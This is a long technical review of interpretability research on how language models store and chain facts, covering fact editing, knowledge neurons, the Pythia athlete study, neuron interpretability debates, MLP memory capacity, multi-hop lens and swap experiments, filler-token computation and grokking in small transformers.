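An edit can change a model's answer without changing the weights that store the original fact, because each layer adds to the residual stream. Suppose layer 17 adds 3 to the score of "Seattle", and an edit makes layer 6 add 8 to the score of "Paris". The model answers "Paris", although the weights of layer 17 still store Seattle. Neel Nanda made this objection in a comment on *Fact Finding* (Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2023), a study of neurons described below. In Nanda's view, ROME inserts "louder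 facts" that drown out the old ones and may partly suppress them, and this cannot be distinguished from a real replacement by any method that only optimises the model's behaviour.

Attempts to make models forget seem to have a similar weakness. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined models trained to unlearn hazardous cybersecurity knowledge and found that most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it.

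The tracing experiment is therefore good evidence of where restoring an activation recovers the answer, and the editing experiment is good evidence of where changing the weights controls it. Both are only weak evidence of which weights stored the fact before any intervention.

### Edits and chained questions

An edit that really replaces a fact should also change the answers that depend on it. Zhong, Wu and colleagues (2023) tested this with *MQuAKE*, a benchmark of multi-hop questions about edited facts. The edited models recalled the new facts accurately when asked directly, but failed badly on questions that required the new fact as one step in the reasoning.

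The edits may have failed to carry over to multi-hop questions because of the order of the layers, rather than because these models had memorised the multi-hop answers separately. Suppose someone edits layer 6 so that the capital of Texas is Houston. The edit's key comes from the word "Texas", which doesn't appear in "The capital of the state containing Dallas is". If the model identifies Texas only at layer 12, layer 6 has already run and the edit has no effect. Later layers may still turn Texas into Austin, since Yu and colleagues found evidence of a second lookup in the upper layers of Llama 2. An edit that fails to carry over is therefore weak evidence of a shortcut, because the model may have reasoned through Texas using a copy of the fact that the edit missed.

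Edits to the first hop can fail for a different reason. ROME chooses v\* so that the model outputs the word "Paris", but the procedure does not require v\* to represent Paris in the form that later layers need to look up, say, its river.

### Knowledge neurons

Dai and colleagues (2022) proposed that facts can be traced to specific neurons, not just specific layers. They used gradients to pick out a few "knowledge neurons" for each fact in BERT, an older model that fills in missing words. Suppressing these neurons made the right answer less probable, and amplifying them made it more probable.

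*What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?* (Niu et al., 2024) argues that the thesis is an oversimplification at best. It shows that the same methods can find and alter neurons involved in grammar, such as the agreement between "this" or "these" and the noun that follows. Methods that find neurons for "these" as easily as for the capital of France are evidently finding neurons that affect a word's score, which is a weaker property than holding a fact. The paper also argues that a model that knows a fact should apply it to equivalent statements, and that edits often fail to carry over to them. Niu and colleagues believe that MLP weights store complicated patterns that don't amount to knowledge, and that researchers should pay more attention to the rest of the network.

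The stricter definition of knowledge is debatable, because by that standard the reversal curse would mean that unedited models know rather little. The grammar result is harder to dismiss, but it leaves open whether a more careful search, limited to one kind of fact, could explain what the neurons do.

### Looking up 1,500 athletes

In *Fact Finding*, Nanda and colleagues tried to explain, neuron by neuron, how Pythia-2.8B looks up an athlete's sport. They chose 1,500 athletes whose sport (baseball, basketball or American football) the model could name. They expected facts to be a good place to find superposition, since there are always more facts to learn. Facts about different people also seldom interfere, because a model never has to recall Michael Jordan's sport and Babe Ruth's at the same token.

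The first part of the project went well. The Google DeepMind team, to which they belonged, replaced more and more of the model with simpler parts and measured how often the result still gave the right sport:

| What remained of the model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The full model, on athletes chosen because it knew them | 100% |
| Sport read directly from the name, using the weights of one attention head | 98% |
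| The same, with no text before the name and no attention after the first two layers | Up to 94% |
| The same, stopping after the seventh layer | 85% |

For athletes with two-token names, the researchers could simplify the network further, to five MLP layers whose input was the sum of a vector for the first name and a vector for the surname. This small network was still right 86% of the time. Although it came from a trained language model, it was simple enough to study in full.

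The network can't do its task by adding up evidence from the first name and surname separately. Suppose a neuron gives each first name and each surname a score, and is active when the two scores add up to more than a threshold. If it is active for Michael Jordan and for Tim Duncan, the four scores together exceed twice the threshold. Michael Duncan and Tim Jordan have the same four scores between them, so the neuron must be active for at least one of them too. The network somehow has to respond to combinations of names.

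The simplest explanation resembles Beckmann's illustration of the Michael Jordan neuron. Individual neurons would recognise pairs of names, each would serve several athletes, and each would directly output everything the model knows about them. Google DeepMind's tests contradicted this in three ways:

- The five layers should work in parallel, each reading the names for itself. Cutting the connections between them damaged performance, especially the connections from the first of the five.
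- The same neurons should matter for every fact about a person. The researchers removed neurons one at a time and measured the effect on nine facts about Michael Jordan. For nearly every pair of facts, the effects were almost uncorrelated. The one moderate correlation was between the year he joined the NBA and the year of an Olympic appearance.
- The neurons that pass the sport on should be the ones that combine the names. To measure this, the researchers compared a neuron's response to a full name with its response to each half of the name:

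excess = response(Michael Jordan) − response(Michael Smith) − response(Keith Jordan) + response(Keith Smith)

The excess is 0 if the neuron just adds up the names and 1 if it has an activation of 1 for Michael Jordan and 0 for the others. For a typical neuron, only about 23% of the excess arose in the neuron itself. The rest was already present in the input it received from earlier layers. The researchers warn against relying too heavily on this test because it involved many subjective choices.

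They then considered a two-stage process called "hash and lookup". Early layers would scramble each full name into a nearly unique vector, so that Michael Jordan no longer resembles Michael Smith, and later layers would attach the sport. The early layers did break up 60% to 70% of the additive structure, on the researchers' measure. But a pure scrambler would treat all names alike, and these layers gave larger outputs for known names. A probe's accuracy at recovering the sport also rose gradually across layers, rather than jumping when the lookup began. The strong version of the hypothesis, in which early layers only scramble names, is therefore false, and the researchers found the weaker version very hard to test.

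One readable neuron was more active for baseball players than for others, and its activation distinguished the two groups with a score of 89, where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. Replacing its activation with the average raised the model's loss (its prediction error) on baseball players from 0.167 to 0.284. But the neuron was also active on "External" in "External links", and the model kept most of its ability to recall baseball players without it.

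The team concluded that there may be little more to explain. If the link between a name and a sport is arbitrary, there is no reason to expect a network that memorises it to use meaningful intermediate steps. They recommended treating the early MLP layers as a lookup table and studying only its output. Nanda later called the results fairly negative and a reason to try other approaches, such as transcoders. The study covered one attribute with three values in one model, so it doesn't rule out a readable mechanism elsewhere.

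### Were neurons misjudged?

In November 2026, two groups argued that neurons are much easier to understand than the field had assumed. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), from Anthropic's fellowship programme, examined both the texts that activate each neuron and what the neuron adds to the residual stream. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B is active for two seemingly unrelated subjects, a password-cracking program and the author of the fourth Gospel. It adds "John" in both cases, for John the Ripper and John the Evangelist. An automatic description of the texts that activate the neuron didn't mention the name.

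Shone and Dunlap found that neurons added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of sampled cases. They usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, but these neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact. Their findings suggest that facts are spread across many neurons, but that those neurons can still be interpreted.

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire, reached a similar view of neurons in general. In a Qwen model with 35 billion weights, setting the weakest 92% of neuron activations to zero raised the loss by only 2.9%. Most neurons had a single role, or one that mattered far more than the others. AI agents wrote a description of each neuron, and a second model used the description to judge whether a passage would activate it. These judgements were 95% accurate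 when the alternative was random text, which is a fairly easy comparison. A harder test used the descriptions to simulate a neuron's strong activations token by token. The simulations undid 73% of the recoverable damage from removing the neuron.

*Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay by Cammarata from the same company, makes the broadest proposal, that most neurons have one main function. Preliminary audits of a 32-billion-weight Qwen model suggest that about 90% do, counting strong positive and strong negative activations separately. Neurons that seem to respond to an arbitrary mixture of things often began with one and came to respond to related things during training. One neuron for the letters "iy" came to cover "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain those letters. Cammarata helped find the best-known early example of superposition, a circuit in an image model,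 and now thinks he and his colleagues misread it. He calls all this a working hypothesis and notes that the percentages depend on how many weak activations one counts.

Other recent work still treats superposition as normal. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) assume that each neuron contributes to several features, depending on context. They add that even if units were perfectly readable, the weights could still show strong connections between two units that never work together, because layers communicate only through a residual stream with limited room. Someone reading facts straight from the weights would therefore find links that have no function. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* found that in AlexNet, an older image model, directions spread over many neurons gave more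 complete and more understandable explanations than single neurons did.

Some of this disagreement is about definitions. *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* lists several tests of whether a unit has a single meaning, including whether it responds to a coherent set of inputs and plays a single causal role. The "John" neuron arguably fails the first test and passes the second. As *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out, a neuron with several meanings also doesn't prove superposition. A model could have no more concepts than neurons and still represent them along directions that don't line up with single neurons.

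The two sides may also have looked at different parts of the network. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) reports that early layers represent many features through combinations of neurons, while middle layers have neurons that seem dedicated to one feature. The athletes' sports came from the third to seventh of 32 layers, but the "John" neuron is in layer 28 of a model with 32. A late neuron that adds a name to the output should be easier to interpret than an early one that helps identify the person named.

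Goodfire's sparsity result is also less informative about facts than it seems. Obscure facts affect very few of the tokens in ordinary text. A model could become unable to recall many of them while its average loss rose by 2.9%, so the weak activations might matter for the knowledge in dispute. Measuring recall of rare facts with those activations removed would be a more direct test.

### How many facts fit

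A model has too few neurons to store each fact in a separate one. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) trained models on invented biographies and estimated that the models could store about two bits of knowledge per weight. At that rate, a model with 8 billion weights could store 16 billion bits, or 1.6 billion facts if each takes 10 bits, which is enough to specify one of 1,024 possible answers. Llama 3.1 8B has roughly 459,000 neurons, so this would be about 3,500 facts per neuron. Real models probably store far less, but even 1% of the maximum would be about 35 facts per neuron.

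This doesn't settle the dispute about superposition. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, thinks that the residual stream is compressed in this way but the neurons are not, partly because superposition everywhere would cause too much interference. One neuron can be used for many facts and still have one meaning. For example, the thousands of input weights of a baseball neuron can together record that thousands of people play baseball. The neuron's output is easy to read, but its input weights are harder to read because they are a sum of thousands of names. If facts are stored like this, Shone and Dunlap could be right that the neurons involved are readable, and *Fact Finding* could also be right that the lookup is not.

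Theorists instead build memories whose workings they already know. *Fine-Tuning Dynamics of In-Context Factual Recall in Transformers* (Huang, Nichani and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple one that recalls every fact perfectly, using three neurons for every possible pair of subject and answer. This memory is easy to interpret, but with 1,000 people as subjects and 1,000 cities as answers, it would need 3 million neurons.

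Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MLPs are Hebbians*, wanted a memory as efficient as those in trained models. They count a fact as stored if the right answer scores higher than every other, and call the gap the margin. Any memory needs a number of weights at least proportional to the number of facts times the logarithm of the number of possible answers. Their construction comes close to this limit without any training:

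MLP output = B · (Ax ⊙ Gx)

The symbol ⊙ means multiplying two lists of numbers entry by entry. The matrices A and G contain random numbers. Only B contains facts, and one adds a fact to it by multiplying the answer's vector by the activations that the subject produces. For a query z, the result is approximately, up to a scale factor:

output ≈ Σ (k(*i*) · z)² · v(*i*), summed over all stored facts *i*

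Here k(*i*) is the subject's vector and v(*i*) the answer's. The squaring keeps other facts from outweighing the right one. Suppose the query matches its own subject by 1 and fifty other subjects by 0.1 each, and that those fifty share one wrong answer. Without squaring, the wrong answer would get a total weight of 50 × 0.1 = 5, compared with 1 for the right answer. Squaring reduces the wrong answer's total to 50 × 0.01 = 0.5 and leaves the right answer's at 1.

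For randomly spread vectors, Garcia and colleagues prove that the margin is at least

1 − c · √(F · log F / (m · d))

where F is the number of facts, m the number of neurons, d the width of the residual stream and c a constant. The number of weights is proportional to m · d, so doubling it allows nearly twice as many facts at the same margin. The margin matters because attention heads deliver a slightly blurred version of the subject. When Garcia and colleagues put a fact-storing MLP into a small transformer, recall became reliable only once the margin was well above zero. The best previous construction needed 15 to 63 times as many weights to do the same job in a transformer.

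In this memory, every neuron helps store every fact, and no single neuron has a readable meaning. The memory is a pure form of hash and lookup, in which random matrices scramble the subject and a final matrix supplies the answer. This construction proves that an MLP layer can store facts efficiently without readable neurons, but it doesn't show that training produces such a memory. Evidence from Pythia suggests that training produces something less tidy, since Pythia's early layers already distinguished known names from unknown ones.

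Garcia and colleagues also prove that any MLP can be rewritten exactly as a memory of this general kind. The result holds for almost any sufficiently large set of examples run through the network, so it doesn't identify which facts a trained network learned or how it arranged them.

The construction does suggest a cleaner way to edit facts. Garcia and colleagues replaced a small transformer's whole MLP with a new one built from the corrected list of facts, rather than adjusting weights one fact at a time. This changed the right facts and almost nothing else, whereas earlier editing methods scored as low as about 30% when a tenth of the facts needed changing. But in a language model, the MLP layers also do work unrelated to storing facts, and nobody has a complete list from which to build the replacement.

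## How facts are chained in one forward pass

To reach Austin by way of Texas, a model has to identify the state in one layer and look up its capital in a later one. Researchers have searched pretrained models for this sequence by checking when the bridge entity (Texas in this example) becomes readable in the activations, and by replacing it to see whether the answer changes to match.

### The first evidence

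In the 2024 study that introduced the "Superstition" question, Yang and colleagues tested the two hops separately, using 45,595 two-hop prompts and three sizes of Llama 2. To test the first hop, they changed the song in "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is" to "Thriller" and applied the logit lens at the end of the song title. If the model identifies the singer, the token "Stevie" should score higher after "Superstition" than after "Thriller". At the best layer, it did for 71% of prompts in the smallest model and 78% in the largest, where chance is 50%.

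To test the second hop, they calculated how the model's output would change if the vector at the title moved slightly towards "Stevie". If the model uses the singer's identity, its output should become more like its output for "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". This happened for 64% of prompts in the smallest model and 61% in the largest. Both tests succeeded on about 40% of prompts, compared with 25% expected by chance. The evidence was strong for the first hop but only moderate for the second, and the second-hop results did not improve with model size.

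Even the first-hop figure of 71% should be read with care. It comes from the last layer of the smallest model, where the vector at the song title can no longer affect the answer because no later layer uses it. The tests also count an increase of any size. But the results varied widely between kinds of question. The evidence was strong for up to 23% of the 52 combinations of relations, including questions about the national anthem of the country led by a named president. The bridge in those questions is a country, the type that models handled best in the later SOCRATES tests.

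Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, traced when each entity appears. One of their prompts is "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", where the bridge is John Lennon and the answer is Yoko Ono. They dropped prompts that a model could still answer without the song or without the word "performer", which removes some shortcuts. They then used Patchscopes to turn vectors into text at the end of the subject ("Imagine") and at the last word ("is"). For questions that the models answered correctly, these were the average layers at which each name first became readable:

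| Model (number of layers) | Bridge at the subject | Bridge at the last word | Answer at the last word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B (32) | 8.9 | 15.3 | 16.2 |
| Llama 2 13B (40) | 7.7 | 18.2 | 16.9 |
| Llama 3 8B (32) | 8.9 | 14.3 | 13.5 |
| Llama 3 70B (80) | 27.1 | 35.2 | 30.7 |
| Pythia 6.9B (32) | 5.4 | 11.4 | 14.1 |
| Pythia 12B (36) | 5.0 | 12.2 | 13.5 |

In all six models, the bridge appeared at the subject before the answer appeared at the last word. Blocking attention between the two positions, along with other tests, suggested that information about the bridge usually moves from the subject to the last word in the middle layers. In three models, however, the answer became readable at the last word before the bridge did. This order would be unexpected if the model always copied "John Lennon" to the last word and then looked up his wife. But each average covers only the questions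 where that name was readable, so the columns cover somewhat different sets of questions.

The readability test was also lenient. Biran and colleagues inserted each vector at every layer of another prompt, sampled three continuations per layer, and counted a success if any of them named the entity, so each vector had 96 chances in a 32-layer model. They still found the bridge entity at the subject in only 46% to 75% of the correctly answered questions.

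At the last word, MLP layers promoted the final answer more often than attention layers did, again in all six models. Geva and colleagues had found the opposite for single facts in GPT-2 and GPT-J. The difference fits the idea that answering a two-hop question takes another lookup in the weights of the later layers, as well as an attention head that copies an attribute from the subject.

### Sending a late result back

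If a model identifies John Lennon too late, the layers that store the fact about his wife may already have run. Biran and colleagues tested this explanation with a method they call back-patching. They ran a question that the model got wrong and saved the vector at one position after, say, layer 20. Then they ran the question again and inserted the saved vector at the same position after layer 8. The vector then passed through layers 9 to 20 a second time, which gave the model extra depth without new weights.

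In all the failed cases where back-patching was tried, the model had answered both single-hop questions correctly. Back-patching produced the right answer in 32% to 66% of these cases, depending on the model and the position.

These rates are generous because a question counted as repaired if any pair of layers worked, and a 32-layer model has 496 such pairs. Hundreds of altered runs will produce many different answers, some of which may be right by luck. Back-patching vectors from an unrelated question would help show how many. Biran and colleagues accept that the method is not a practical way to improve answers, since nobody knows in advance which pair of layers to use.

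The explanation also predicts that the bridge should appear later in questions that models get wrong. It appeared three layers later in Llama 3 8B, but only 0.2 layers later in Llama 2 7B, and slightly earlier in two of the other models. A late bridge is probably one of several causes of failure.

Yu and colleagues, who studied the recall of "Mozart's mother", built a related repair into the model itself. Their "back attention" lets lower layers use information that higher layers computed at other positions. Pan and colleagues report that it substantially improved accuracy on two-hop questions. The improvement is better evidence that missing depth matters, because nobody picks the best result for each question afterwards.

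### Texas in the Dallas graph

In March 2025, Lindsey and colleagues published an attribution graph for the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They used a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million features, kept the features that mattered most for this prompt, and grouped similar ones by hand. In simplified form, the graph has these links:

- "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features.
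- "Capital" features activate features that promote the names of capitals, which the researchers labelled "say a capital".
- "Texas" and "say a capital" together promote Austin.
- "Dallas" also promotes Austin directly, without Texas.

The last link is the shortcut. Because the graph describes a replacement for the model, Lindsey and colleagues then changed the same features in the original model:

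| Change | Effect |
|---|---|
| Suppress "Dallas" | "Texas" weakens, "say a capital" hardly changes, and the model names other state capitals |
| Suppress "capital" | "Say a capital" weakens, and "Texas" hardly changes |
| Suppress "say a capital" | The model continues with something other than a capital |
| Replace "Texas" with "California" | The model answers "Sacramento" |

The researchers suppress a group of features by setting them to a negative multiple of their normal values. This goes further than removing the features, so the effects may be larger than the features' normal contribution.

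Replacing the Texas features gives more convincing evidence. Lindsey and colleagues swapped in California features, taken from the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas, and the answer changed. The original prompt still contained the word "Dallas", so a model that relied only on the shortcut from Dallas to Austin would have kept answering "Austin". Features for places that are not US states could also change the answer, though they had to be injected more strongly.

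The swap doesn't measure how much each route contributes without intervention. The researchers chose how strongly to activate the California features, and a strong enough signal could outweigh a shortcut that normally contributes much of the answer. The prompt was also selected from the method's successes. Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The Dallas graph therefore shows that a production model can chain two facts in its activations, but not how often it does.

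### Replacing a spider with an ant

Gurnee and colleagues tested many questions in July 2026, using the Jacobian lens to intervene as well as to read. To replace one concept with another, they exchange the amounts of the two tokens' lens directions in a vector h:

new h = h + (b − a) · v(spider) + (a − b) · v(ant)

Here a is the amount of "spider" in h and b is the amount of "ant". If a is 3 and b is 0.5, the swap lowers "spider" by 2.5 and raises "ant" by 2.5. The swap doesn't change h outside these two directions.

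With the exchange made at every token position, the model's top answer to the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" changed from 8 to 6. Neither animal appears in the prompt, so a memorised link from webs to 8 can't explain the new answer.

For a broader test, they used 50 two-hop questions and replaced each bridge with a random alternative of the same kind. A swap counted as a success only if the model's top output became the answer that fits the new bridge. Swaps succeeded in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and in 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

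The failures are harder to interpret, because the model may have used a shortcut on those questions or the lens direction may have captured too little of the concept. A related experiment suggests that the second explanation accounts for some of them. Gurnee and colleagues took prompts that name a country, such as "The capital of France is", and exchanged France for China. The same swap could make the model give China's capital, language or continent, depending on the question. Across countries, months, animals and number words, the swap worked in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when they doubled its strength. It failed most often where the lens had shown the original concept only weakly, especially with number words. A failed swap is therefore weak evidence that the model did not use the bridge.

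A successful swap shows that a direction can control the answer, but the model may not depend on that direction in normal use. Gurnee and colleagues list one-step recall among the tasks that don't depend on the lens directions, even though swapping those directions often changed the answers to one-step questions about France. Removing the strongest lens directions is a better test of dependence, and they found that it impaired multi-step reasoning while leaving most other abilities intact.

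### Does the bridge already contain the answer?

The swap might also work without any chaining. If the "spider" direction overlaps with the direction for "8", and the "ant" direction with the one for "6", swapping the animal directions also partly swaps the answers.

An outside researcher described a subtler version of this objection in a public review that Anthropic had requested. In the prompt "The capital city of the country that makes champagne is", champagne might evoke a general French direction, and the request for a capital might add a direction for capital cities. If the sum of the two points to Paris, the model can answer without identifying the country as France. Swapping France for China would then replace French associations with Chinese ones, and the sum would point to Beijing.

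Gurnee and colleagues tested the objection by swapping either the bridges (spider and ant) or the answers (8 and 6) at various depths in Sonnet 4.5. The bridge swaps took effect a median of about 17 percent earlier in the model. If those swaps worked by carrying part of the answer, both kinds of swap should work in the same layers.

The reviewer accepted this as evidence against both versions of the objection and thought the shared-direction account unlikely. The reviewer's group also reproduced part of the work on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model, using a lens built from 25 prompts instead of 1,000. In some of the prompts they looked at, however, swapping the answer was about as effective as swapping the bridge.

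A shared direction would produce that result, so the objection remains open for those prompts. The result could also occur if, in some layers, the model has begun to compute the answer while other components are still reading the bridge, since either swap would then work. The reproduction was preliminary, and a cruder lens could also obscure a difference in timing.

The objection is much more plausible for questions about capitals than for questions with numbers as answers. Paris is strongly associated with France in general, but it is hard to see why a general spider direction plus a request for a number should point to 8, or why an ant direction should point to 6. Questions with numbers as answers are therefore a better test of chaining.

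Arithmetic is a harder case still for the objection, because 21 has no special association with 49. Gurnee and colleagues gave Opus 4.5 the prompt "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", which requires these steps:

4 + 17 = 21, then 21 × 2 = 42, then 42 + 7 = 49

The lens showed none of the three values in roughly the first third of the model. They then rose through the rankings together until about 71% of the way through, where they separated. 21 reached the top first, 42 followed about eight percentage points of depth later, and 49 reached the top only in the final layers. Patching experiments confirmed that the values affected the answer at these depths. The reviewer was persuaded partly because concept directions computed from simple averages, without the lens, worked in the same layers.

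The steps may overlap more than this suggests. Gurnee and colleagues examined 25 evenly spaced layers, about one every four percentage points of depth, so 21 and 42 reached the top only about two measurements apart. The example is good evidence that a model can carry out steps in order, but it doesn't involve recalling facts about the world.

### What the lens directions leave out

The lens finds only concepts that match single tokens, so it may miss much of how a model represents a bridge. To measure how much, Gurnee and colleagues built a probe for each bridge. The probe for China, for example, was the average activation over prompts that hint at China in different ways and ask different questions about it, minus the average over all bridges. They split each probe into a combination of 25 lens directions and a remainder. The lens part typically accounted for only 10% to 15% of the probe's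 variance.

They then repeated the swaps on 90 two-hop questions:

| What they exchanged | Answer matched the new bridge |
|---|---|
| The lens directions for the two names | 60% |
| The lens part of each probe | 61% |
| The remainder of each probe | 28% |
| The remainder, with the lens part held at its original value | 6% |

The small lens part had more than twice the effect of the much larger remainder. The remainder seems to work mostly by causing later layers to write the new bridge into the lens directions, because its effect nearly disappeared when the researchers prevented this (last row).

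The 6% may understate the remainder's effect on its own, because holding the lens part at its original value keeps the original bridge in place. In a swap from China to France, for example, the later layers received France from the remainder and China from the lens directions. The test shows which signal prevails when the two conflict, but not what the remainder would do without a competing signal.

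The lens part also has an advantage because the lens favours directions in which small changes grow coherently as they pass through the model, as Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026) show in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*. Such directions should have large effects on the output. Ostrow, Qian and colleagues take no position on whether these directions form a "global workspace", Gurnee and colleagues' term for a shared set of representations that many parts of the model can use. The conclusion about chaining doesn't depend on whether they do, because it requires only that changing the bridge changes the answer in the right way and at the right depth.

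### When the answer appears first

These experiments suggest an orderly process in which the model finds the bridge in earlier layers and the answer in later ones. In January 2026, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-Order Inversion*, argued that this picture fails for longer chains. They tested GPT-J and Llama 3 8B on MQuAKE questions with two to four hops, keeping questions where the model got both the full question and every single hop right. Like Biran and colleagues, they used Patchscopes to find the earliest layer at which each entity became readable. These are their results for Llama 3:

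| Hops | First bridge at the subject (average layer) | Answer at the last word (average layer) | Questions where the answer appeared before the first bridge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.6 | 10.1 | 37% |
| 3 | 4.1 | 4.6 | 46% |
| 4 | 5.6 | 4.2 | 70% |

The two-hop averages are consistent with facts being recalled in order, but the answer came first in more than a third of individual two-hop questions and in most four-hop questions. These proportions cover only questions where both entities were readable, which was 116 of the 275 four-hop questions.

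Liu and colleagues propose that a model recalls many related entities early, at several token positions at once, and that later attention layers select the answer. The bridge often appears first because that order is the most likely, but the model doesn't have to finish one hop before the next. They think an early trace of the answer at the last word acts like an intuition that can influence the final choice. They also suggest that back-patching works by strengthening this trace rather than by giving the model time for another lookup.

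The early readings may be partly accidental. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that vectors from low layers can make Patchscopes produce common names, such as countries and cities, that happen to match an entity in the question. When they filtered out the outputs least similar to the question, the inversion in the four-hop averages remained but shrank from 1.4 layers to between 0.2 and 0.8. A more direct check would count, for example, how often "Europe" appears at the same position and layer when the right answer is "Asia". If wrong continents appear almost as often as right ones, the early reading reflects that the question asks for a continent, rather than that the model knows which one.

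Their interventions support the idea of an early intuition mainly in GPT-J, the weaker model. Disturbing its early activations at the last few tokens reduced the probability of the answer more than disturbing those at the subject, and the effect grew with the number of hops. In Llama 3, the last tokens mattered much less than the subject. But the percentages in the table come from Llama 3, and in GPT-J the first bridge still appeared before the answer on average, even with four hops. The inversion is therefore clearest in Llama 3, where the early trace seems to matter less.

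The two accounts can both be right if they describe different routes to the same answer. A route that uses Texas to find Austin has to produce Texas first, but a direct association between Dallas and Austin could make "Austin" weakly readable in an early layer, before the first route finishes. The Dallas graph contains both routes. The two results don't directly contradict each other, because Gurnee and colleagues measured when a change to the bridge affects the output, while Liu and colleagues measured when a name first becomes readable.

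The results on longer chains conflict with the orderly picture if it means that a model always solves each hop in its own group of layers, in the order of the question. Possible false readings make it hard to know how strongly the results count against that claim. Swapping the bridge in questions where the answer appears early would help settle this. If the final answer changed to match the new bridge, the early trace would have had little influence. If the answer stayed the same, the model would probably have used the association, provided that the swap worked on comparable questions.

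### Computation over filler tokens

A model can also spread the computation over meaningless tokens between the question and the answer. *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) studied this in two large open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2. One question asks for the atomic number of tungsten plus that of carbon (74 + 6 = 80). Adding filler such as dots raised accuracy on questions like this from 21% to 24% in DeepSeek and from 27% to 35% in Kimi. When DeepSeek had to recall only one number and add it to another given in the prompt, accuracy rose more, from 54% to 72%.

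On the two-fact questions, the logit lens usually showed the first number near the start of the filler and the second further along. The sum appeared in late layers just before the answer. When the model got the question wrong, both numbers were readable but the sum was missing, so the model had recalled the facts without adding them. A Jacobian lens gave nearly the same results.

To test whether the model used this information, Brauer and colleagues replaced the filler positions' stored keys and values, which later tokens read through attention, with those from another question. In the one-fact task, this raised the other question's answer from about 96th to 11th in the model's ranking and made it the output 13% of the time. In the two-fact task, they replaced only the keys and values at the 12 positions where the lens showed the first number in at least 15% of questions. This had 93% of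 the effect of replacing all the filler, so the numbers affected the answer from the positions where the lens showed them.

The largest gain was on systems of equations, where DeepSeek's accuracy rose from 31% to 61%. The intermediate values appeared in the same order by layer as without filler, but were spread across the dots. This suggests that the model was doing its usual computation at more positions rather than producing a hidden chain of thought. The size of the gain is puzzling because each equation depends on the one before and filler adds no layers. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) found that the most helpful filler token differs between models. It also cautions that filler changes token positions and attention patterns, so extra computation may not account for the whole gain.

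## How training produces chaining, and why it fails

Researchers study how chaining arises by training small transformers from scratch on invented facts, with one meaningless token for each entity and relation. If the tokens were real names, a single fact would look like "Dallas, state → Texas" and a two-hop fact like "Dallas, state, capital → Austin".

### Chaining appears long after memorisation

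Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, trained an eight-layer model on 40,000 random facts about 2,000 entities. They set aside 5% of these facts, which the model saw only as single facts. They chained the other 38,000 into two-hop facts and added some of those to the training data. The speed of learning depended on this ratio:

ratio = two-hop facts in training / single facts available for chaining

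Suppose the single facts are that Dallas is in Texas and what the capital, motto and governor of Texas are. These four facts give three two-hop facts about Dallas, so the ratio of two-hop to single facts is 0.75. Adding the fact that Lubbock is in Texas makes five single facts and six two-hop facts, a ratio of 1.2. The ratio is therefore high when many facts lead to and from the same entities.

At a ratio of 7.2, the model got more than 99% of its training data right after about 14,000 steps, but until then it had never answered more than 9.2% of new two-hop questions correctly. Its accuracy on new questions became almost perfect only after about 50 times as many steps. This delayed generalisation is called grokking. At a ratio of 18, the model reached 96.7% on new questions before it had finished memorising the training data. Adding more entities at the same ratio did not change this pattern.

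Wang and colleagues attribute the delay to how much the model has to store. At a ratio of 7.2, a model that memorises everything stores 40,000 single facts and 273,600 two-hop facts. A model that chains needs at most two copies of each single fact, or 80,000. Models learn to memorise sooner, but weight decay, which steadily pushes weights towards zero during training, favours the solution that stores less in the long run. As this explanation predicts, stronger weight decay made the model generalise sooner.

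The model's activations changed in the same period. The logit lens showed the bridge entity, Texas, in the middle layers from the start of the delay, but changing the vector that encoded it hardly affected the answer until much later, because the model was still relying on memorized answers.

### Facts that never served as a second hop

The 5% of facts that the model had seen only singly were a different matter. After 2 million steps, it still could not answer two-hop questions made from them. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* repeated the experiment in August 2026, again with eight layers and a ratio of 7.2, and added questions that mix the two groups of facts. Researchers call facts "in-distribution" if they were available for two-hop training and "out-of-distribution" if they weren't:

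| First fact | Second fact | Final accuracy on new two-hop questions |
|---|---|---|
| In-distribution | In-distribution | About 100% |
| Out-of-distribution | In-distribution | Over 80% |
| In-distribution | Out-of-distribution | Near 0% |
| Out-of-distribution | Out-of-distribution | Near 0% |

The model could recall each of these facts on its own. It took longer to learn to use an out-of-distribution fact as the first hop, and it never learned to use one as the second.

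In *How does Transformer Learn Implicit Reasoning?* (2025), Ye, Yao and colleagues narrowed down the cause by removing certain facts from the second position in the two-hop training data while leaving them in the first. The model then failed only on questions that needed those facts as the second hop. It also learned to use facts as second hops sooner when they appeared more often in that position during training.

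They think the success with new first hops is partly an artifact of the format. Later tokens can't affect the vector at "state", so training on "Dallas, state" also trains the first hop of "Dallas, state, capital". This happens less in English, where "The capital of the state containing Dallas" and "Dallas is in the state of" begin with different words.

### What the upper layers learn

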